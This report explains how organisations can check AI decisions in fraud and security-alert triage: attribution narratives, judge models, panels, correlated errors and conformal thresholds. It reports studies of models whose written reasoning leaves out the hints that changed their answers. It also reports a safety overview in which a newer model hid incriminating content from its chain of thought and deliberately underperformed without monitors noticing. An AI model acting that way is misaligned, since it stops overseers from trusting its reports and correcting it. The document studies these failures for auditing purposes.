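The researchers also describe a test with irrelevant changes, such as listing equivalent transactions in a different order, but they report no result for it. This gap is serious because a system that changed its verdict after any disturbance could do well on the other tests. They acknowledge that small edits may be unrealistic and that results on synthetic data may not carry over to a bank. The best version missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts, so explanations that respond to evidence don't guarantee good decisions.

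### Feature attribution and the stories told about it

Analysts often explain conventional machine-learning models with feature attribution, which divides a model's score among its inputs. The most common method is SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each input with its average effect on the score.

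Suppose a fraud model's average score for a payment is 10 points. The score is 20 counting only that the payee is new, 30 counting only that the amount is large, and 60 counting both. The new payee adds 10 points when it is counted first and 30 when it is counted second, so its SHAP value is the average, 20. The large amount adds 20 or 40, so its value is 30. The two values and the average score of 10 add up to the payment's score of 60.

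SHAP values do not directly show what would change a verdict. Suppose the bank flags payments that score above 25 points. The new payee accounts for 20 points of this payment's score, but with a familiar payee the payment would still score 30 and be flagged.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes how OCBC, a Singapore bank, uses SHAP to help find money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A model made of many decision trees scores each customer using 280 features, such as the ratio of incoming to outgoing payments. For this type of model, software can calculate SHAP values exactly. A language model then turns the ten largest values into a short narrative for analysts.

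Analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the bank's older rules. They said the narratives made alerts easier to assess than charts of SHAP values did. However, the system shows analysts the narrative with the alert, so a persuasive narrative could have influenced some of their confirmations.

To choose a language model, the bank had evaluators score narratives that three candidates wrote about 20 confirmed mule alerts. The evaluators didn't know which model had written which narrative. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-OSS-120B scored 4.20 for factual accuracy, Qwen3-Next-80B 3.65 and Gemma-3-27B 2.55. Narratives from all three models exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misinterpreted the ratio of incoming to outgoing payments.

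A tenfold error in a narrative can mislead the analyst even when the underlying SHAP value is faithful to the detection model. In this system, a SHAP value of 0.34 multiplies the model's estimate of the odds that a customer is a mule by about 1.4. A narrative that reported the value as 3.4 would imply that the feature had multiplied the odds by about 30.

A program can prevent this kind of error relatively easily by comparing every number in the narrative with the SHAP table, or by inserting the numbers itself and leaving only the surrounding words to the language model. When a language model makes the decision, there is no such table, so a program can check the facts in the model's explanation but not how much each one affected the decision.

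Across 400 customers, the 15 most influential features made up only about 46% of the total attribution, so a narrative based on ten may omit much of what raised a customer's score, even if its numbers are accurate. The evaluation also used only confirmed mules, so its 20 alerts can't show how often narratives exaggerate the case against innocent customers, where exaggeration would probably do more harm.

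The attributions did show that the customer's age had the largest average effect, with older customers receiving higher scores. The bank needed to know this and would not have learned it from the 89% yield. Zhang and colleagues suggest that criminals may find older people easier to recruit, but acknowledge that using age creates a risk of discrimination.

### The same verdict for different reasons

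If a system repeats a verdict but gives a different reason each time, at least some of its explanations are doubtful. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested this with judge models that checked whether other models had followed written instructions. The tasks were from human resources and included performance reviews and statements of career goals.

Four language models wrote 320 texts from invented employee profiles. The same models then judged every text 90 times against a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review had no more than 200 words. The settings made the judges' outputs as repeatable as possible. Software extracted the main reason from each justification and grouped equivalent reasons. Reasoning stability was the share of runs whose main reason fell in the largest group.

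On average, the judges gave the same verdict in more than 99% of runs, but their reasons varied much more:

| Question | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|
| Does the review have no more than 200 words? | 19% |
| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35% |
| Does the review avoid corporate jargon? | 76% |
| Does the review mention at least two project examples? | 96% |
| Does the review include the required phrase about areas for growth? | 99% |

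An AI judge checking whether a text meets a length requirement might report 185 words in one run and 192 in the next for the same text. Both counts support the verdict, but at least one must be wrong. An auditor who saw only the verdicts would think the judge counts words reliably. The same could happen with a security rule that allows no more than five failed logins.

Reasons that vary between runs are less worrying when the question is a matter of opinion. A judge may call a career statement action-oriented and cite the word "transform" in one run and "lead" in another, and both may be good reasons. The grouping was also strict, since it treated word counts of 155 and 156 as different reasons. An auditor can therefore use a low score to decide where to look, but it does not prove that a reason is unfaithful.

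A high score does not prove that a stated reason is faithful. The system at the caterer's bank could cite the invoice every time and still decide by the age of the account. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for exact checks, such as counts and required phrases, and language models only for questions that require interpretation.

### Reasoning written before the verdict

Many newer models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because it could have influenced the verdict. Researchers test whether the text discloses what influenced an answer by adding a hint to the question and, when the hint changes the answer, checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

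*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts early evidence that a model's stated reasoning can omit what changed its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed this with answers suggested by a supposed expert. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

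Young extended the test to 12 models with published weights, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. A judge model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones.

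How often the model acknowledged a hint in its reasoning depended heavily on the type of hint. It acknowledged 79% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 54% of those attributed to a professor and 36% of those presented as its own earlier answer. Case files often contain similar cues, such as a manager's opinion or a note that the system dismissed an earlier alert. If triage models behave the same way, their stated reasoning will often omit these influences.

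A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. OCBC uses that model to write its narratives, although those narratives explain another model's score. A company that saves only the final explanation may be discarding the more informative text.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Scoring the same answers with a different method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68% to 99%. Young compared the automatic methods with each other but not with human labels. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice its score in 2025, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. An auditor should therefore run the test on the company's own system, with hints that could appear in the cases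 it handles.

Reasoning that mentions a hint may still omit other causes of the answer. Researchers can test whether a model uses its written steps by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with earlier Claude models, and Young reports that the effect varied considerably from task to task.

Defenders of this kind of monitoring reply that reasoning can be useful without being completely faithful. Baker and colleagues argue that a monitor needs only text that tends to reveal the behaviour of concern. For example, if the reasoning behind a triage verdict includes "no records found, so the alert is harmless", a reviewer has good reason to reopen the case, whatever else influenced the verdict.

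Newer models may reveal less in their stated reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could better control what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it deliberately performed badly without the monitors noticing. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, OpenAI's technical description of the model, as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

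OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so they do not show how often Astra would give an unfaithful reason for closing an ordinary alert. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, a company that moves its triage system to a newer model can't assume that the written reasoning will remain as informative, and OpenAI says that auditors need methods beyond reading it.

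### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations instead of its text. One method uses a probe, a small program trained to detect a piece of information in the numbers the model computes. For example, a probe might indicate whether a triage model has chosen "dismiss" before it writes its reasons.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research that used probes in this way and found that some models settled on an answer early but kept writing out reasoning. If a probe shows this for a particular alert, the reasoning after that point probably did not produce the verdict, however careful it looks.

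A probe shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model used it. The caterer's account age might be easy to detect inside a model even if it has no effect on the verdict. To test whether it has an effect, a researcher can alter the internal numbers that represent it and see whether the verdict changes. This test has limits similar to those of changing a fact in the case file. The altered numbers may be unlike any that the model normally produces, and another part of the model may lead to the same verdict.

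Methods that examine a model's internal numbers can support or undermine a specific explanation for a single verdict, such as "the account's age mattered". They can't provide a complete list of causes, because researchers find only what they look for. A company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have access to those numbers, but it can still change facts in the case and run the model again to see whether the verdict changes.

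### Are reasons necessary?

Some researchers think organisations should avoid the problem by using models that people can understand directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the opaque model and nobody would need both. She also argued that simple models are often just as accurate when the data consists of meaningful features, such as a customer's age or number of transfers.

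OCBC's complex model did much better than its rules, but those rules considered features separately, with thresholds that people had set by hand. Rudin recommends models that learn from data and remain simple enough to read, such as a short scorecard. Zhang and colleagues did not test one, so the bank doesn't know whether it needed the more complex model.

Rudin's argument is harder to apply to a system that reads emails, policies and unfamiliar log entries, because no short scorecard can do that. Systems such as Code-as-Auditor use a language model to extract facts, then apply readable rules to them. This solves only part of the problem, because the extraction is still opaque.

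Others think testing outcomes is enough. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors rightly use treatments that work in trials even when nobody fully understands why. By this argument, a bank should care whether its system catches money laundering, and a convincing explanation adds nothing once the miss rate is well measured. This is a useful warning against accepting convincing explanations in place of good results.

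The argument is weaker when failures are rare or opponents choose the cases, because past results are then a poor guide to the next attack. A counterfactual test on a few dozen payments could show that a system clears nearly every payment from an old account, and the bank could fix this weakness before criminals found it.

A person who wants to challenge a decision also needs to know the reasons for it, even if the system has a good record. If a bank blocks someone's account, she needs to know what information the bank counted against her and what she could show to correct it. Knowing that the bank is right 99% of the time doesn't tell her either of these things.

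### What an explanation must contain under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a full right to an explanation, partly because the regulation uses the word "explanation" only in its introductory recitals.

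In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, made the duty more specific. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as insufficient. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how, and to challenge the decision.

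On this wording, a plausible explanation that doesn't match the decision would not be enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual test shows. Simply handing over the algorithm does not meet the requirement, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

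The company can't refuse just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled out national laws that deny access as a general rule whenever trade secrets are involved.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, however, the Court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A bank that blocks customers mainly because of an AI system's score may therefore still have to explain the decision, even if an employee approved it. When a security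 team closes an alert about a server, there may be no affected individual who could use the right. In money-laundering cases, laws against tipping off suspects can prevent a bank from explaining its decision.

An explanation can also be faithful but useless to the person who receives it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Edwards and Veale with the point that an accurate attribution is not a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object to the decision. OCBC could truthfully tell a customer that her seven-day payment ratio had a SHAP value of 0.34, but she couldn't do much with it. If the bank told her instead that three incoming transfers had made her account look like a money mule's, she could show that they were rent from her flatmates.

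## Can a second AI system check the first?

An organisation that cannot rely on a system's explanations can use AI to check its verdicts. In the simplest version, called self-review, the same model rereads its own work. A company can also use a separate judge model, or a panel of judge models that vote. In a more elaborate arrangement, one model proposes a verdict, another argues against it and a third decides. These methods can check far more cases than human reviewers can, but a checker that makes the same mistakes as the first system will approve those mistakes.

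### A model that reviews its own work

Tsegai and colleagues tested five approaches on ALERT-BENCH. Two of them, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, reviewed their own verdicts before finishing, and in both cases the review did more harm than good.

| Approach | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts broken | F1 before review | F1 after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 16 | 79 | 0.665 | 0.550 |
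| Chain-of-Verification | 25 | 132 | 0.669 | 0.371 |

Self-Refine mainly changed dismissals to escalations, 73 in all. False alarms rose from 8 to 65, but the number of attack alerts caught fell from 116 to 110. With Chain-of-Verification, the number caught fell from 121 to 67, and false alarms rose by 53. A stricter or more lenient threshold would not have fixed the reviews, because both missed attacks and false alarms increased.

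In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had found no new record since its first verdict, so it was only reinterpreting the records it already had. Tsegai and colleagues suspect that the model's earlier reasoning, which was still in its context, distorted the review. All of these results come from GPT-4.1, and newer models may review themselves better.

Repeating the investigation did not help either. A majority vote of three runs missed slightly more attack alerts than a single run of the same method. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a similar effect in forecasting, where ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

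### A challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to avoid these failures. It has three agents that run on a language model (the Strategist, the Adversary and the Judge) and an ordinary program, the Executor, that searches the logs. An investigation works as follows:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. The Executor runs them and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed to run.
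2. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict and cites the evidence for it. If it has used up its searches, it must commit on the evidence it has.
3. The Adversary receives the proposal and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It checks that the cited facts are in the record, then points out evidence that contradicts the proposal or names specific evidence that is missing.
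4. The Judge weighs the proposal and the challenge against the evidence. To escalate, it needs concrete signs of an attack. To dismiss, it needs a positive reason to think the activity harmless, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. If important evidence is missing, it can order another round, up to a total of three.

The agents can add entries to a shared ledger but cannot change or delete earlier ones. The Strategist may propose a different verdict in a later round, but its first proposal stays on record.

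In one case, a user logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes from a single internal address. The Strategist proposed escalation because the timing looked automated. The Adversary replied that the record showed no failed logins and no outside address, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, compared with 40% for the best of the five earlier approaches. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, but that rate would not carry over to a real queue because 18% of the sample alerts were attacks. The false alarm rate is more informative. AIDA escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, and at that rate the invented company from earlier sections would have about 1,200 false alarms a month instead of 9,910. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, or roughly $11,000 for the company's 100,000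 alerts.

### Which parts of AIDA helped

The Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 alerts, each time correctly changing an escalation to a dismissal. This cut false alarms from 43 to 12 but caught no attacks that the Strategist had missed. AIDA's low miss rate came from the Strategist's investigation, which followed the cautious instructions described earlier.

The researchers also removed agents one at a time and tested the system on a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of which were attacks. The last column counts tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

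| Version | Who decides | Attack alerts caught | False alarms | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | Strategist | 50 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Without the Judge | Adversary | 51 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Without the Adversary | Judge | 52 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| Full AIDA | Judge | 50 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

Removing the Judge lowered F1 from 0.952 to 0.895, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A challenger with the final say seems to escalate too readily. The Adversary's contribution is unproven. Without it, the system caught two more attack alerts and raised three more false alarms while processing less than half as much text. The differences in alert counts could easily be due to chance, but a security team that worries more about missed attacks than false alarms might reasonably leave the Adversary out.

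AIDA also had an advantage over the approaches it beat, because its designers built it to fix failures they had seen on the same 1,247 alerts and tuned its instructions on other alerts from the same attack. They then tested it unchanged on a second recorded attack from the same collection, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. This is encouraging, but with only 20 attack alerts, the true miss rate could be as high as about 25%. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that independently collected logs from other organisations would be a further test.

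The underlying model mattered at least as much as the arrangement. With Qwen3.5 9B, a small model with published weights, AIDA matched its GPT-4.1 score of 0.952. With Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.098, and further rounds with that model corrected 18 wrong verdicts but made 33 correct ones wrong.

AIDA's only miss in the second scenario was the one described earlier, where a search found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge both accepted that incomplete evidence. Withholding the Strategist's reasoning could not prevent this, because all three agents worked from the same search results. The Judge can order more searches, but only if it detects that something is missing.

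### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, they both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they fail on exactly the same cases, they both miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is each checker's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. With *p* at 10%, a correlation of 0.2 gives 2.8%, and a correlation of 0.56 gives 6%.

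The invented company's triage system mistakenly closes alerts for ten real attacks a month. A second system that reviewed every closed alert and missed 10% of attacks would leave one undetected if its misses were independent of the first system's. If the two systems' misses had a correlation of 0.56, it would leave six.

In ALERT-BENCH, the five original approaches all missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts. With the same miss rates but independent failures, they would have had about nine misses in common. Some alerts may be hard for any system, and the five approaches also shared one model and one set of search tools.

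Attackers can make the overlap worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others that shared its structure. An intruder who gets the triage model to dismiss an attack may therefore also get past a similar checker without extra effort.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

A judge from a different developer can still make the same mistakes as the system it checks, although companies often choose one hoping it will fail on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models had more errors in common if they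 came from the same company, or if both were accurate, even when different companies made them.

These shared errors distort a judge's scores. If the judge and the model it is scoring would give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it correct. The judges in the study therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer to the question is wrong.

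*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity between models with a statistic that, like kappa, counts only agreement beyond chance. The statistic allows for each model's accuracy and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

All nine AI judges that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B to be right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

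More recent measurements also found correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, so a weaker model may catch some errors that a second leading model would repeat.

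Nobody has published comparable figures for alert triage with these models, and the correlation could be higher or lower there. The existing evidence is still a reason to measure how much the two models' errors overlap before relying on the second.

### Panels of judges

The case for a panel goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more often than not and votes independently, a majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows. Correlated errors break the second condition. Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of votes,

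*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise the total above 2.6.

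Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 pairs, 9.1% of their verdicts were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, but even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation.

Kohli's panel scored 72.0%, about the same as its best member at 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of them.

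Other results favour panels. Verga and colleagues showed in 2024 that a panel of small models matched human judgements better than one large judge did, at about a seventh of the cost. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only 2.6 independent votes but still beat every individual member. A company without labelled cases can't tell which single judge is best, but a panel at least protects it against picking the worst.

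A panel of judges from different model families is not necessarily more independent. In SynthAVE, judges from the same family had a correlation of 0.53 and those from different families 0.34. In Kohli's study the gap was much smaller, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. Software engineers have a related problem when they run several versions of a program and compare the outputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) examined programs that AI agents wrote from one specification. Of the 146 pairs that were in different programming languages and had a defined correlation, 81 consisted of programs that failed exactly the same tests.

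A vendor can also overstate the sample size of a panel's results. If ten judges each assess the same 100 alerts, the vendor might treat their 1,000 votes as separate observations, but the sample is still only 100 alerts. Hossain and colleagues found that this mistake created an apparently significant difference between two sets of answers in up to 28% of their comparisons.

### Judges compared with a human checklist

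Agreement among judges does not show that they apply a rule correctly. Dussert tested this with the 49 exchanges and checklists described earlier, which cover subjects such as privacy and transparency. For each exchange, Dussert answered four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response acknowledged its limitations. Four small models then answered the same questions in three different orders.

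| Judge | Average agreement with the human answers | Range across question orders |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 69.1% | 60.7–74.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.3% | 64.1–69.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.2% | 57.1–65.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | 51.5% |

The order of the questions mattered a great deal for some subjects. Reordering them, without changing the exchanges or the rules, lowered Phi-4-mini's agreement on privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%, close to the roughly 50% that flipping a coin would give.

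Mistral 7B shows why consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy. Its agreement rate was the same in every order, and its stated reasons matched its scores 93% of the time, yet it was wrong on almost half of the questions, barely better than a coin flip. *The Stability Trap* found judges with steady verdicts but unstable reasons, whereas Mistral 7B was steady in both. Some judges described a violation correctly in their reasons and then marked the response as compliant. A program can catch many such contradictions without being given the right answer.

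Averaging the four judges gave 61.8% agreement, no better than a typical judge alone. When Dussert assigned each subject to the judge that had done best on it, agreement rose to 72.6%. But Dussert used the same 49 exchanges to choose the judges and to score them, so agreement would probably be lower on new cases.

All four models were small enough to run on a laptop, and larger ones may do much better. Dussert also labelled the cases alone, so some disagreements may be errors in the labels. Each subject had so few exchanges that its true agreement rate could differ from the measured rate by as much as 30 percentage points.

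### Validating a checker

A company should test a checker on human-labelled cases from the same stream of alerts, payments or controls that it will check, because results from other tasks can mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% on the first set of comparisons that Hossain and colleagues used, but only 71% on a set about safety.

The most important figure is the share of the first system's mistakes that the checker catches. Suppose testers plant 600 attacks and the triage system misses 60. A checker that catches 540 of the 600 has a catch rate of 90%, but if it misses the same 60, it adds no protection. The company can learn this only by scoring the checker on those 60 alone. If the testers had planted only 60 attacks, the triage system would have missed about six, too few to measure the checker's catch rate reliably. Keeping a file of confirmed past misses is a less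 laborious way to build up such cases.

The checker also needs testing on correct verdicts, because Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification did most of their damage to those. All these tests need repeating when either model changes.

Some of the human-labelled cases should be kept for testing the checker. Nobody should use them to write its instructions, train it or choose the members of a panel, and the people who label them should not see either system's verdict. The sample should include decisions on which both systems agreed. If people look only at disagreements, they will miss the mistakes that the two systems share, and the correction for an imperfect checker described earlier will be based on the wrong cases.

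A judge model can reduce the amount of human labelling needed, but the reduction is limited. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the system it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

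## Which decisions should go to a person, and how much does that help?

Because AI checkers repeat some of the mistakes they are supposed to catch, most organisations also have people review cases. People can't review everything, so under selective automation the system decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. Statisticians call this selective prediction, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces it to Chow's work in 1957.

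### When closing costs less than reviewing

Suppose a missed attack costs the invented company €500,000 on average and a review costs €25. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it costs *p* × €500,000 on average. Assume for now that a reviewer always recognises an attack. Closing is then cheaper only when

*p* × 500,000 < 25, or *p* < 1/20,000.

An alert that is 99.9% likely to be harmless should therefore still go to a person, because closing it costs €500 on average, 20 times the price of a review.

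The company's triage system doesn't meet this standard. The 90,000 alerts it closes each month include ten attacks, or one in 9,000, which together cost €5 million. Reviewing all 90,000 would cost only €2.25 million, but it would take 15,000 hours, the work of about 100 full-time analysts.

The company can do better by reviewing some groups of alerts and closing others. In the earlier example, 6,000 of the closed alerts involved servers with customer data and included eight of the ten attacks, or one attack per 750 alerts. Reviewing those alerts would cost €150,000 and could prevent losses of €4 million. The other 84,000 alerts included two attacks, or one per 42,000, so closing them without review is cheaper.

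The threshold is only as accurate as the estimate of the damage. If a missed attack costs €50,000, closing an alert saves money only if the chance of an attack is below 1 in 2,000. At €5 million, the chance must be below 1 in 200,000. A company that counts its own losses but not those of the customers whose data it holds will close too many alerts.

Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison from *READY or Not* (2026), which evaluates AI agents together with the people who review their work. The two systems compared differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but to reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. A system needs less review if its confidence is low on the cases it gets wrong.

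### Probabilities too small to check

To apply the cost threshold directly, the company needs the system's probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Of the alerts that the system gives a 1 in 20,000 chance of being an attack, about one in 20,000 should be an attack.

A few thousand cases can't confirm a rate this low. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, as the system estimates, reviewers who check 3,000 such alerts have an 86% chance of finding no attacks. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, they still have a 22% chance of finding none.

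By the rule of three, the company would need about 60,000 clean checks to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 20,000. At €25 each, the checks would cost €1.5 million, and the company would have to repeat them whenever it changed the model.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control avoids this problem by setting the threshold from labelled cases, so the system's scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves that the method works for any model, however opaque, as long as a more cautious threshold never increases the error it is meant to limit.

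Suppose the company wants its system to close no more than 5% of attacks:

1. It collects a calibration set, for example 199 past attacks that nobody used to build the system.
2. It runs the system on them and records how suspicious the system rates each one.
3. It raises the closing threshold as far as it can while keeping (attacks closed + 1) / (199 + 1) at or below 5%. At most nine of the 199 attacks may fall below the threshold.
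4. From then on, the system closes alerts that score below the threshold and refers the others to a person.

As a precaution, the added 1 counts the next attack as a miss. The company then has a guarantee that the chance of closing the next attack is at most 5%.

This guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a worse threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that marks polyps in medical images, with a limit of 10% on the share of each polyp it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so individual splits could easily exceed 10%. The guarantee also limits only the average miss rate, so it can hold even if the system always misses a rare kind of attack.

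A stricter limit requires more labelled cases. With *n* cases, the lowest limit the formula can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1). If the company labels ordinary alerts and wants no more than 1 in 20,000 of them to be a wrongly closed attack, it needs to label at least 19,999.

Calibrating on known attacks takes far fewer examples. One in 1,000 alerts is an attack, so a system that wrongly closes 5% of attacks misses one per 20,000 alerts, or five a month. The formula needs only 19 attacks to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, although a larger set gives a steadier threshold. This limits the total number of misses, but an individual closed alert could still have a greater than 1 in 20,000 chance of being an attack.

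### Guarantees that a useless system can meet

A system that refers every case to a person never dismisses a real attack, so it meets any limit on misses. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, shows that this weakness affects every guarantee about the share of all cases that a system decides wrongly. That share equals the proportion of cases the system decides multiplied by its error rate on them. A system that decides 4% of cases and gets all of them wrong still meets a 5% limit.

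Vague verdicts can have the same effect. A system that can't tell password guessing from other ways of stealing credentials makes fewer errors if the scorer accepts "credential theft" for both. Li therefore recommends fixing the categories in advance and requiring the system to decide a minimum share of cases.

Li tested conformal risk control on six language models that matched attack alerts to one of four techniques. Across three datasets and four error limits, the share of wrong automatic answers stayed within the limit in 90.3% of configurations, and the models correctly handled an average of 83.4% of alerts without a person. Every scored alert was an attack, so the test doesn't show how often a system would dismiss an attack as harmless.

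### Trust or Escalate

A security team usually cares most about the error rate among the cases that nobody reviews. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method that limits this rate for judge models. The judges in the study read two texts and predicted which one people would prefer.

The method starts with a very strict confidence threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it uses a calibration set of 500 human-labelled cases to calculate an upper bound on how often the judge disagrees with people when its confidence is above the threshold. It stops before the bound exceeds the permitted disagreement rate. The result holds with 90% probability for the calibration set actually used, which is a stronger guarantee than one that holds only on average over possible sets.

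Asking models how confident they were worked poorly because they were overconfident. Jung and colleagues instead ran each judge several times, each time with sample judgements from a different human annotator, and used the agreement between runs as the measure of confidence. This roughly halved GPT-4's calibration error. A cheap model judged each pair first and passed the pair to a stronger model if its confidence was low.

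The researchers tested the system on summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement with people, over 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Method | Pairs judged without a person | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 judges when its stated probability is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold tuned without a safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
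| Jung and colleagues' method | 55.7% | 90.8% |

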